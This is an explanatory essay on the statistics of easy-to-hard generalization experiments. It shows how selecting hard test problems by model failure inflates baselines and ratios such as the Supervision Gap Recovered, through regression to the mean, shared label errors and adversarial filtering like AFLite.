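# Circularity of model-derived difficulty in easy-to-hard generalization experiments

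## How experiments decide which problems are hard

Easy-to-hard generalization is a language model's performance on hard test problems after training only on easy problems labelled with correct answers. Every experiment needs a rule for telling hard problems from easy ones. Human-derived difficulty is based on people's judgements, school levels, success rates or solve times. Model-derived difficulty is based on the errors, loss or success rate of one or more models. A model-derived rule therefore selects test problems on which models fail, and the test then measures whether a model fails on them. How much such a test can show depends on the details of the rule, starting with which models' failures it counts.

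### Why researchers train on easy problems

People can label easy problems cheaply and almost always correctly, but hard ones can be expensive to label and easy to get wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite specialised physics questions, of which people with a doctorate, or studying for one, can get as many as 40% wrong. They also consider it plausible that hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones and contain twice as many errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a million lines of extremely complicated code, written by a model more capable than its reviewers, as an example of output that nobody could check with confidence. The scalable oversight problem is the general difficulty of giving a model a good training signal when people struggle to tell whether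 its outputs are correct.

Easy-to-hard training is one possible way to handle problems that people cannot label. People would label the problems they can, train the model on those, and rely on it for the rest. This only works if training on the easy problems also improves the model's answers to the hard ones. Hase and colleagues suggest that it might, because a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already acquired in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, rather than teaching it a wholly new skill. They suggest this happens largely regardless of how hard the later questions are. If training on easy problems does not help with hard ones, the failure could be difficult to notice, because the model might still do well on every problem that people can check.

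Weak-to-strong generalization is a different experiment motivated by the same worry. Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. Weak-to-strong generalization is the stronger model's performance after this training. It is usually scored by the performance gap recovered, which is the fraction of the gap between the weak model's performance and the stronger model's performance with correct labels that this training closes. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a group of Claude models searching for better methods reached a score of 0.97 with one pair of small models, where two human researchers had reached 0.23.

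Weak-to-strong training uses labels that contain mistakes, while easy-to-hard training uses correct labels on problems easier than the ones the model will face. A weak supervisor will often label easy examples well and hard ones badly, so discarding the badly labelled examples leaves roughly an easy-to-hard training set. But a method could cope with wrong labels and still not help with problems harder than any in its training set, so a high performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong training is poor evidence for easy-to-hard generalization.

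### Three arms and a ratio

In the standard design, researchers take problems with known answers, sort them by difficulty, and keep the easiest and hardest, usually dropping the middle. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, Hase and colleagues counted problems with two or three solution steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. When a measure had no natural boundary, they used the 30th and 70th percentiles as cutoffs. A study's hard set consists of the test problems it classifies as hard.

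The evaluated model then goes through three arms, and the researcher scores all of them on the hard set:

- no training at all, which gives the zero-shot baseline;
- training on easy problems;
- training on other hard problems, which gives the hard-to-hard ceiling.

"Training" here can mean adjusting a small set of added weights, fitting a simple classifier to the model's internal states, or putting eight or ten solved examples into the prompt. For a fair comparison, the easy and hard training arms need the same number of examples. This limits their size, because hard problems are scarce and each one used for training can't be used for testing. Hase and colleagues took science questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, and only 603 of them were at college level. For the methods that fit a classifier or adjust weights, they limited both arms to 160 examples.

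The ceiling is there because a low score after easy training is ambiguous by itself. Perhaps easy data make a poor substitute for hard data. Or perhaps the model lacks the knowledge, and 160 hard examples would have done no better. To separate the two cases, Hase and colleagues defined the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR):

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the hard set. Easy is the score after training on easy problems, Hard is the score after training on hard problems, and Unsupervised is the score with no training. Suppose a model answers 40% of the hard set correctly with no training, 52% after easy training and 55% after hard training. Easy training raises the score by 12 points and hard training by 15, so SGR is 12/15, or 0.8. An SGR of 0 means that easy training was no better than no training, and an SGR of 1 means that it was as good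 as hard training.

This ratio uses the evaluated model before training as its baseline, whereas the performance gap recovered uses the weak supervisor. Hase and colleagues chose their baseline because a strong model with no training can already outperform a trained weak model, in which case part of the "recovered" gap would be due to pretraining.

SGR measures a share of a gain, so it doesn't show how well the model performs overall. A baseline of 5%, an easy-trained score of 13% and a ceiling of 15% also give 0.8, though the easy-trained model still gets 87% of the hard set wrong. SGR also becomes unstable when training on hard data helps little. With a baseline of 40% and a ceiling of 42%, one extra point for the easy-trained model changes SGR by 0.5. And since all three scores come from the hard set, the rule used to select that set affects every term in the formula.

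Whichever difficulty score researchers choose, they must know the right answers to the hard set to mark it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that such answers would not exist for real tasks beyond human capability. The hard problems in these experiments are therefore stand-ins for problems that people cannot label, and a difficulty measure amounts to a claim about which problems with known answers resemble those.

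### Difficulty taken from people

Five human sources of difficulty matter most for the experiments in this field.

- School grade: the level at which a pupil or student would normally meet the question. ARC, a set of American school science questions, has an eighth-grade item on what harm a dam can do to a river. Eighth grade is the top of the range that Hase and colleagues used for ARC, so the item counts as hard.
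- Expert rating: specialists judge how hard the question is. In GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, two expert validators each give a rating on a four-point scale. One item, with the label "post graduate", asks what distinguishes a particular method of depositing thin films with short, intense pulses of plasma.
- Counted reasoning steps: the number of intermediate results a solution must combine. A GSM8K problem asks for the yearly cost of a driver, given the distance to work, the working days, a price per mile and a monthly bonus. Hase and colleagues present it as an eight-step problem. Planning tasks allow the same treatment: *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes easy-to-hard generalization as training on three-step plans and testing on five-step ones.
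- Solve time: how long people need. Multiplying 4,817 by 3,962 by hand takes most people minutes and 7 times 8 a second or two, though neither calls for specialised knowledge. Hase and colleagues name solve time among the things that make a problem hard, but none of their seven measures records it.
- Human success rate: the share of people who get the problem right, or a rating computed from their wins and losses. On the chess website Lichess every attempt at a puzzle counts as a game between player and puzzle, and both receive an Elo score, the rating that chess players use among themselves. Burns and colleagues show a puzzle at Elo 695, where the queen takes a rook with check, and another at Elo 2253, where the answer is a queen move to f5.

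These sources differ in how directly they measure what matters, whether people can supply a correct label. A success rate measures it fairly directly, at least for the people who tried. Contest entrants work under time limits, though, so an expert with more time might easily label a problem that most of them missed. A step count is less direct, because a long chain of simple sums is tedious but easy to check. Hase and colleagues also used the length of the question in words and the length of the answer in characters. Treating these properties of the text as human measures assumes that longer means harder for people.

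### Difficulty taken from models

Model loss is higher when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. One college computer science question in MMLU asks for the minimum number of time units needed to run a set of assignment statements with unlimited processors. If a model gave the right option a probability of 0.9, its loss (the negative natural logarithm) would be 0.11. At 0.25, the same as random guessing among four options, the loss would be 1.39 and the question would rank as much harder. Hase and colleagues used a refinement of this measure called minimum description length. For the versions that involve training, they trained each rating model on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples in turn and averaged its confidence in the correct label. A problem therefore counts as hard if models still have low confidence in its correct label after training on many similar problems.

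Model success rate is a simpler measure. The model attempts a problem several times, with some randomness in its outputs, and the score is the fraction of attempts that are correct. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) measured this over ten attempts per problem on a puzzle in which seven objects change places in a series of swaps and the model must report where each ends up.

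A scale fitted to many models takes more explaining. It comes from educational testing, where examiners face pupils of unequal ability and questions of unequal difficulty and want to estimate both together. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 0.5 when the two are equal, 0.88 when ability is 2 units higher, and 0.12 when ability is 2 units lower. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, put language models in the place of the pupils. Their data are a table with a row for each problem, a column for each model, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. From this table alone they estimated one difficulty per problem and one ability per model, choosing the values that best fit the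 ones and zeros. They then sorted the problems in each dataset into ten difficulty bins of equal size. The hardest bin for ARC contains a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving.

The Rasch formula is not specific to language models. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) fitted scales from the same family both to mathematics contests, using the percentage of human entrants who solved each problem, and to the answers of thousands of language models. Whether a Rasch difficulty is human-derived or model-derived depends only on whose answers were used. If every model has tried every problem, the estimated difficulties rank the problems in the same order as a count of how many models got each one wrong. The formula also estimates the spacing between problems and can handle missing answers.

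### Who does the rating

Rating models are the models whose answers determine which problems count as hard. Their relationship to the evaluated model varies widely between studies.

Sometimes the model that rates the problems is also the model being trained. Pikus and colleagues measured each model's success rate on the training problems before any training, then trained that model on the 10% of problems with the lowest rates. They tested the models on separate problems.

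Other studies take the ratings from a weaker or related model. Hase and colleagues averaged the loss of four models with roughly 7 billion parameters each and used the result to pick hard problems for models of up to 70 billion. The small models stand in for people who cannot label the problems they want a stronger model to solve. Burns and colleagues used a family of models with the same architecture and pretraining data. They defined a problem's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that gets it right, provided every larger model does too. If the smallest of four models answers correctly, the next one fails and the two largest succeed, the problem's difficulty is the size of the third. They applied the difficulty cut-off only to the training examples and kept the full test set.

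The rating can also come from a large population of models. Kordi and colleagues collected the answers of thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and Ding and colleagues drew on the same source for three of their six datasets. With so many models, the mistakes of any single one have little effect on the rating.

Using model-derived difficulty ratings to choose test problems may make an experiment circular. Suppose a study calls the problems a model answers wrongly hard, trains the model on easy problems, and finds that it still does badly on the hard ones. That might show a limit on what carries over from easy training. But the model's score was bound to start low because the problems were selected for its wrong answers, and some of any later change may come from that selection rather than from the training. Ratings from a weaker model, or from thousands of models,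 are less closely tied to the evaluated model, but the link persists to the extent that models tend to miss the same problems. Even if the selection did not distort the statistics, the test problems might not be relevant. The experiment is meant to study problems that people cannot label, but problems chosen this way can include ones that people can label, such as a third-grade question about a rolling ball.

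## What selecting test problems by model failure does to the results

An experiment that uses a model's failures to choose its hard test problems can be circular in three ways, any of which can occur without the others.

- The researcher uses the same random errors twice. A model fails some problems through bad luck, those failures put the problems in the hard set, and the researcher then counts the same failures as a measurement of how the model does on that set.
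- The rating models and the evaluated model share blind spots. They also fail together on label errors, which are test problems whose recorded answer is wrong or whose question has no single right answer.
- "Hard" comes to mean hard for models, although the experiment was meant to be about problems that people cannot label.

Reusing random errors is a statistical mistake that a fresh run of the untrained model mostly fixes. Shared failures are much harder to remove. The change in what "difficulty" means isn't a mistake if the researchers only wanted to know about problems that are hard for models.

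### Bad luck counted twice

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, proposes repeated runs to separate the three explanations in its title. A single failure can't separate them, so a hard set built from single failures mixes problems the model nearly always fails with problems it often solves but happened to miss.

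Suppose a dataset has 1,200 problems, and the model's chances of solving them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model tries each problem once and fails 600, which become the hard set. The same model then tries the hard set again, with no training in between. A problem that the model solves with probability p has a probability of 1 − p of landing in the hard set, and then a probability of p of being solved. The average of p(1 − p) over the whole range is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6, so the model solves 200 of the 600 problems on the second attempt, and its score on the hard set rises from 0 to 33%.

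A stricter rule for selecting hard problems helps. If the hard set contains only problems that the model failed on all four attempts, it has 240 problems, and the model solves 40 of them (1/6) on a fifth attempt. In general, a model solves 1/(k + 2) of the problems that it failed on all k attempts when it tries them once more.

This is regression to the mean, the tendency of a group picked for extreme scores to score less extremely when measured again. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) gives the standard formula, in which the expected distance from the average on the second measurement is the first distance times the correlation between the two measurements, with both distances in standard deviations. In the example, the correlation between two single attempts is 1/3. The average is 50% and a failed problem scores 0, so it starts 50 points below average. On the next attempt it should be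 a third as far below, about 17 points, which again gives 33%.

The even spread is an assumption, and a model's chances of solving real problems often bunch near 0 and 1. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks in writing advanced mathematics in a form that a computer can check. All nine solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved another 59. These counts are across models, not across repeated attempts by one model, but if one model's chances bunch in a similar way, fewer of its failures are on problems it would probably solve on another attempt. With a moderately U-shaped spread (a beta distribution with both parameters at 1/2), the fresh scores are 1/4 after one failure and 1/10 after four. If the model always solved or always failed each problem, there would be no regression.

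Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured the effect on a real model. They had Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, attempt 60 competition problems 128 times each, and it never solved 25 of them. They then gave the same model another 128 attempts at each, with no further training, and it solved 7 of the 25 exactly once. Some studies of self-improvement report the share of previously unsolved problems that a model solves at least once after training. By that measure, this model gained 28% without any training between the two sets of attempts. Over all 110 such comparisons, the figure was 17.6%. An even spread of success rates would have given about 50%, so assuming one overstates the regression here.

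How much this matters depends on the scoring. Seven correct answers in 3,200 attempts is a success rate of 0.2%, which would barely change average accuracy but would look like a publishable result to a researcher who counts "newly solved" problems.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) use that kind of count in *MATH-Beyond*. They collected mathematics problems that small models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, treated the untrained model's score as zero, and counted every later solve as an expansion of that model's abilities. Three models trained by reinforcement learning from the same parent solved between 5% and 10% of the parent's 115 failures. Without a second run of the parent, it's hard to know how much of a gain that size is luck. The rates for Qwen3-8B can't simply be subtracted from these, because the model, the problems and the number of attempts all differ.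 Mayilvahanan and colleagues do tell future users of the benchmark to evaluate the untrained model first. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the 59% and 66% that they report for two models trained on a stronger model's solutions.

### The effect on the Supervision Gap Recovered

Suppose the untrained model scores 33% on fresh attempts at the 600 problems it failed once, and that it scores 38% after training on easy problems and 43% after training on hard problems. Then SGR, the gain from easy training divided by the gain from hard training, is (38 − 33)/(43 − 33), or 50%. A researcher who instead takes the baseline from the run used to select the problems, where the score was 0 by definition, gets 38/43, or 88%.

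The error is largest when easy training doesn't help. The easy-trained model then scores 33%, the same as the untrained model, so the correct SGR is 0. Using the reused baseline of 0 instead of the real 33% gives 33/43, or 77%, because SGR becomes the easy-trained score divided by the hard-trained score. Those two scores can be close for reasons unrelated to training.

The table shows how the error shrinks as the selection rule becomes stricter. The calculations assume that chances are evenly spread and that easy training always adds 5 points and hard training 10, so the correct SGR is 50% in every row.

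| Failures required | Share of problems selected | Fresh untrained score | SGR with the reused baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 out of 1 | 1/2 | 33% | 88% |
| 4 out of 4 | 1/5 | 17% | 81% |
| 10 out of 10 | 1/11 | 8% | 73% |
| 128 out of 128 | 1/129 | 0.8% | 54% |

Four failures in a row sounds like a demanding test, and it still leaves most of the error in place.

Reuse can also favour the opposite conclusion. If researchers want to show that models fail on hard problems, and they quote the selecting run as the model's score, they report 0 where a fresh run would give 33%. It also distorts comparisons between models, since the model that did the selecting has its own bad luck built into the test and its competitors don't. (Phang and colleagues studied this unequal treatment in language models.)

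Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. Xu and colleagues had the untrained model always choose its most probable next word, and ran it twice on 200 mathematics problems. In the second run it missed 9 problems it had solved in the first, and solved 6 it had missed. Most such changes come from the way a server processes many requests together. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time cut the changed verdicts from 8% to 2%. But a second run with almost the same failures may be falsely reassuring, because training changes the model's weights, and even useless training could turn some near misses into correct answers. Rerunning the untrained model wouldn't detect that. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, recommend a control that is identical to the real intervention apart from the thing under study. Here that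 would mean training the model on something that shouldn't help.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists debated this problem years earlier under the name "double dipping". *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines it as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. Double dipping distorts the estimates and invalidates the significance tests unless the result would be statistically independent of the selection if there were no real effect.

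Suppose training does nothing. If the researcher reruns the untrained model on the hard set to get a baseline, the measured gain should be zero on average, however the problems were chosen. If the researcher instead reuses the run that selected the problems, the measured gain is positive on average, because selecting failures kept the unlucky attempts and dropped the lucky ones.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how large the distortion can be. They scanned people's brains as they looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select the points in the brain that responded differently between conditions. They then split the data in two, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but random numbers put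 through the same procedure gave equivalent results. When they selected the points without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and stayed statistically significant. The first analysis had therefore failed to distinguish the real finding from the false one.

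They also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57. They didn't conclude that the main claims of those 57 papers were wrong, since some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims. The same caution is sensible with easy-to-hard experiments, where a reused baseline could change SGR slightly, from 50% to 54%, or greatly, from 0% to 77%.

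Research on unconscious perception offers a closer parallel, because it also selects for failure on a test. Psychologists would select participants who scored at or below chance on a test of awareness, find that they still did better than chance on some other task, and conclude that they had processed the material unconsciously. Shanks simulated 200 participants whose awareness and performance scores had a correlation of 0.28. Those with awareness scores at or below zero averaged 64 on performance, against 101 for the whole group. The simulation included no unconscious processing, and some participants had scored lower on the awareness test than they would on average. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* makes the same point about single trials. Some are rated in the lowest visibility category only because of noise, so the ratings understate how visible they were.

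Regression to the mean also affects the easy problems. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe an example in which researchers group brain cells by their activity before an intervention. Afterwards, the quiet cells are more active and the active cells are quieter, a pattern that noise alone could produce. In the 1,200-problem example, the model solves only two thirds of its "easy" problems on a second attempt. The accuracy gap between easy and hard problems falls from 100 percentage points on the run used for selection to 33 on the next.

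Human-derived difficulty is noisy too. When researchers built a replacement for the test images of the ImageNet image collection, they chose images partly by how often people agreed with an image's label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces a bias in the new set to error in measuring that frequency. Likewise, a mathematics problem that only five pupils have tried could end up in the wrong difficulty group. But the pupils' luck is unrelated to the evaluated model's luck, so this error mixes some easy and hard problems without lowering the model's baseline.

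### Failures that models share

If one model's failures determine the hard set and another model is evaluated on it, the evaluated model's chance errors don't affect the selection. Its score may still be low for reasons other than difficulty, the simplest being a wrong answer key.

When the hard set consists of problems that a rating model fails, a better model produces a set with a larger share of label errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 problems (2%) have a wrong recorded answer. A model that solves 90% of the 980 sound problems fails 98 of them. It is also marked wrong on the other 20, assuming it never happens to give the wrong answer in the key, so label errors make up 20 of its 118 failures, or 17%. A model that solves 98% of the sound problems fails only about 20 of them, so about half of its failures are label errors.

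The assumption matters because a model can match a wrong answer in the key, for example by memorising the dataset or making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. If each model matched half of the wrong answers, label errors would make up 9% of the weaker model's failures and 34% of the stronger one's.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) lists best model scores of 96.8% on GSM8K and 92.3% on MMLU. If 2% of GSM8K's reference answers were wrong and the best model matched none of them, those errors would account for 2 of the 3.2 points it lost. The same error rate on MMLU would account for 2 of the 7.7 points lost there.

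*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that traced 63% of the audited error cases to errors in the benchmarks themselves. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, built by rejecting any question that leading language models could answer correctly. A question with a wrong recorded answer passes this filter almost automatically, because a model's correct answer won't match the recorded one. Expert reviewers checked the questions after filtering, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) still found a wrong or physically impossible reference answer in 16 of the 99 physics questions that its reviewers examined closely. Those 99 weren't a random sample, and the error rate before filtering is unknown, so the 16 errors can't all be attributed to the filter.

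Label errors in the hard test set have little effect on SGR. If 17% of the set has wrong answers that no model ever matches, all three scores shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. Label errors in the training data do more harm. Under the same assumption, the problems that the rating model solved contain no label errors, while a hard training set selected by the same rule as the test set has wrong labels on 17% of its problems. Those errors could well lower the hard-to-hard ceiling. If it fell from 43% to 41% in the earlier example, SGR would rise from 50% to 63%, and easy training would look better only because the hard training data were worse.

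Models also share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Difficulty alone would spread their wrong answers across more options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they had shared characteristics or were more accurate. Choosing a rating model from a different company therefore gives only limited independence. In *AutoformBench*, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of what the other had solved in 30 of 36 pairs of models, so if a strong model failed a task, a weaker one had probably failed it too.

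Some shared failures have little to do with a problem's difficulty. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list errors in automatic marking, such as rejecting a correct answer because it lacks the word "Answer:" in front. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), which examines tasks for AI agents working at a command line, likewise warns that a failure may come from missing context, the software around the model or the program that checks the result. A failure filter collects such problems, and any training whose examples show the expected format might fix them. If learning the format adds 10 points to both the easy-trained and hard-trained scores in the earlier example, they become 48% and 53% against a baseline of 33%, and SGR rises from 50% to 75%. That gain is real, and a fresh baseline won't remove it, but it doesn't come from handling harder problems better.

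### Hard for models, easy for people

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an extreme case. It tests models on 85 visual items, such as counting faces or counting the separate pieces of a figure. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models scored 10.6%. A model-derived rule would put nearly all of these items in the hard set, yet people could label them cheaply and almost without error. If training on easy problems failed to help with these items, researchers could fix that by labeling some of them and training on those.

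The mismatch also appears in ordinary mathematics, though it is milder. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had GPT-5 rate their problems for human difficulty, using human-rated problems as a guide. The median rating was 4 out of 10, and none of the 41 problems that every base model failed in 1,024 attempts rated above 6.5. These ratings are a model's estimate of what people find hard, but even allowing for some error, the problems look like fairly standard high-school competition material.

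Selecting test problems by model failure also excludes problems that people can't label but the model can solve. Suppose there are 100 problems that people can't label, and an untrained model reliably solves 60 of them and solves the other 40 a tenth of the time. It scores 64% on the full set. The filter discards most of the 60, and the model scores 10% on the remaining 40, where it was already known to struggle. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model for problems that people can't label would want to know the 64% score and which answers to trust.

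It is reasonable to study problems that are hard for models. *MATH-Beyond* is a benchmark for training methods meant to extend what a model can do, so it makes sense to choose problems that the model fails to solve. Researchers go wrong when they present a result about such problems as a result about problems too hard for people to supervise.

### What more rating models can fix

Averaging over many rating models removes most of the effect of luck. If each of M models tries a problem once and their luck is independent, the standard error of the average success rate is at most 50/√M percentage points. That is 25 points with 4 models and 1.6 points with 1,000. If the evaluated model is one of the 1,000, its own attempt moves the average by at most 0.1 points and has almost no influence on which problems count as hard, so even reusing that attempt as a baseline would do little harm.

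Averaging results across models preserves whatever the models have in common. One can think of each model's result on a problem as a combination of a part that all models share, a part specific to that model, and luck. With more models, the specific parts and the luck average out, and the shared part remains. The shared part includes real difficulty, common misconceptions and label errors, and adding more models won't separate them from one another.

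Averaging success rates over many models can make the effect of label errors worse. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 problems have wrong answers that no model ever matches. Their average success rate is exactly 0, while the correctly labeled problems usually score above 0 because at least one of 1,000 rating models gets them right by chance. The 20 mislabeled problems therefore rank as the hardest in the dataset. If researchers use the hardest tenth as their hard set, all 20 are among its 100 problems, so mislabeled problems make up 20% of the hard set, compared with 2% of the full dataset.

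*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions at that end of the scale, which all 37 models answered incorrectly, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On one of them, all 37 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six more, 36 did. The models may share a misconception, or they may be right and the answer key wrong, and someone would have to read the questions to find out. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

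Averaging over many models also doesn't change what "hard" refers to. The rating that put the third-grade question about a rolling ball in the hardest bin still came from models, thousands of them.

### True by construction or found by experiment

When the rating model is also the evaluated model, its accuracy has to fall as difficulty rises. Suppose researchers sort problems by how many of four attempts the model got right. If the model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its expected accuracy on a fifth attempt is 17% for problems with no successes, then 33%, 50%, 67% and 83% for those with one to four. A different spread would change these numbers, but accuracy would still fall with difficulty unless every problem were equally likely to be solved. So this decline isn't evidence that the model generalizes badly. With a different rating model, the decline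 isn't guaranteed, but it is very likely because the models' failures overlap. The selection also causes the low zero-shot baseline.

Selecting problems the model failed doesn't settle whether easy training will raise the score on the hard set above a fresh baseline. The researchers picked the problems before training, and past failures don't determine what training will do. How this gain compares with the gain from hard training is also an empirical question, if all three scores come from fresh runs and the hard training labels are sound.

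Kordi and colleagues mainly claim that generalization gets weaker as the gap between training difficulty and test difficulty grows. Their difficulty scores come from models, but when researchers compare models trained at different levels on the same test problems, every model faces the same selection. Training on distant levels could still have helped as much as training on nearby ones, but they report that it didn't. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. Their finding is about difficulty for models, and the effect could be weaker or stronger if people rated the problems.

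## Test sets filtered to keep what a model gets wrong

Invented numbers can show that selecting test problems by model failure distorts scores, but not how large the distortion is in practice. Phang, Chen and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered the same tests with 18 rating models, then scored all 18 models on every filtered version. Only the filtering model changes between versions of a test, so the experiment isolates the effect of that choice. The models are small and old by current standards, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. None of them trained only on easy problems, so the experiment gives no SGR.

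### How the AFLite filter works

AFLite is an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset. It works from the rating model's internal representation of each example, which is a long list of numbers. Phang and colleagues, whose version has six steps, call the rating model the adversary.

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data (10% for the two larger datasets, 5,000 examples for the others).
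2. Run every training and test example through the adversary and record its representation.
3. Split the training examples at random into two parts. Fit a weak classifier to the representations in one part, and use it to predict the labels of the other part and of all the test examples. Repeat this many times with new splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the fraction of its predictions that were correct.
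5. Remove the most predictable training examples, up to a fixed number per round, and every test example whose score reaches a threshold.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining examples, and stop when a round removes too few.

If the threshold is 0.75 and 50 of 64 classifiers label a test example correctly, the example scores 0.78 and the filter removes it. The classifiers are deliberately weak, so if even they can predict the label from the adversary's representation, the example is easy for that adversary.

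Earlier users of AFLite filtered a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data. Phang and colleagues kept the test examples out of the fitting in step 3 so that these examples couldn't influence the filter. For most adversaries, the first round alone removed more than half of the test examples.

### The same models on differently filtered tests

In two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. For scoring, Phang and colleagues trained fresh copies of all 18 models on the full training data instead of reusing the copies from the filtering, so a model's chance errors couldn't count in both steps. But each fresh copy still had the same pretrained base as one of the adversaries.

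On the unfiltered MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45% (random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%). SNLI scores also fell to just above chance. The filter lowered scores less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, perhaps because the models hadn't mastered those datasets to begin with, which left the weak classifiers fewer easy examples to remove.

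These models were trained on easy and hard examples together, so 45% is roughly what ordinary training achieves on the filtered MNLI test. In an easy-to-hard experiment on the same test, the hard-to-hard ceiling would probably be within about 12 points of guessing, which is too small a gain for a stable SGR.

The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Some of this is probably noise. When 18 models score between 35% and 45%, neighbours in the ranking are only about 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 examples were left in the test, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the ranking would be unreliable even if the filter affected every model equally.

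Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered by an adversary that shared its pretrained base. All but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, dropped several places, and none rose. Noise doesn't explain this, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the middling models up. So rating problems with one copy of a model and evaluating another copy is only a partial fix. It removes the shared chance errors but leaves the shared pretraining, which was enough to lower a model's rank by several places out of 18.

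Each MNLI and SNLI test example was labelled by five people and included only if at least three agreed. Filtering with a stronger adversary model left examples on which the annotators agreed less. The examples removed in the first round had high agreement whichever adversary was used. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low-agreement examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. When the vote was three to two, a model that picks the minority label isn't clearly wrong, but its answer is still scored as an error. Phang and colleagues suggest testing how well models predict the full distribution of human labels.

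They also suggest filtering with several adversaries together, so that the penalty doesn't fall entirely on one model. They don't expect this to reduce the excess of disputed examples, because the excess appeared with every adversary.

### Examples written to defeat a model

Another way to build a hard test is to have people write new examples until a model gets one wrong. Paid writers did this for ANLI, a dataset with the same three labels as MNLI, working against BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. Phang and colleagues trained models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on each round. About half of the models scored at chance on the first round. On the second and third, most scored at chance, except the largest DeBERTa models, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance.

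The score below chance is the most telling result here, because a model that finds a question too hard should do about as well as guessing. To do worse, it has to favour the wrong answers systematically, and the writers had collected examples on which another copy of RoBERTa-Large did so.

The results on AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension set built in a similar way, were milder. Scores fell as the adversaries got stronger, but almost every model stayed well above chance. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusions from these results because only two of the models they tested had served as adversaries for these datasets. In general, they advise against measuring the difficulty of such a dataset with the model that helped build it.

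### Wrong labels among the hardest examples

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, had already looked for mislabelled examples among those that a model fails to learn. They trained RoBERTa-Large for several passes over a dataset and recorded, after each pass, the probability it gave each example's recorded label. An example was "hard to learn" if this probability stayed low throughout. One such example, from the fill-in-the-blank dataset WinoGrande, says that Jason, unlike Joel, got into a deep financial hole because one of them managed his fortune poorly. The recorded answer is Joel, but it should be Jason.

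To test whether a low probability for the recorded label points to a labelling error, researchers deliberately swapped 1% of the WinoGrande training labels, choosing examples that the model had learned easily. After retraining, the model gave the swapped labels low probabilities. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify swapped examples from this probability alone, and ran it on the original data. Two of them relabelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) also reports that hard-to-learn examples are often mislabelled and contain the least information that a particular model can use to predict the recorded label.

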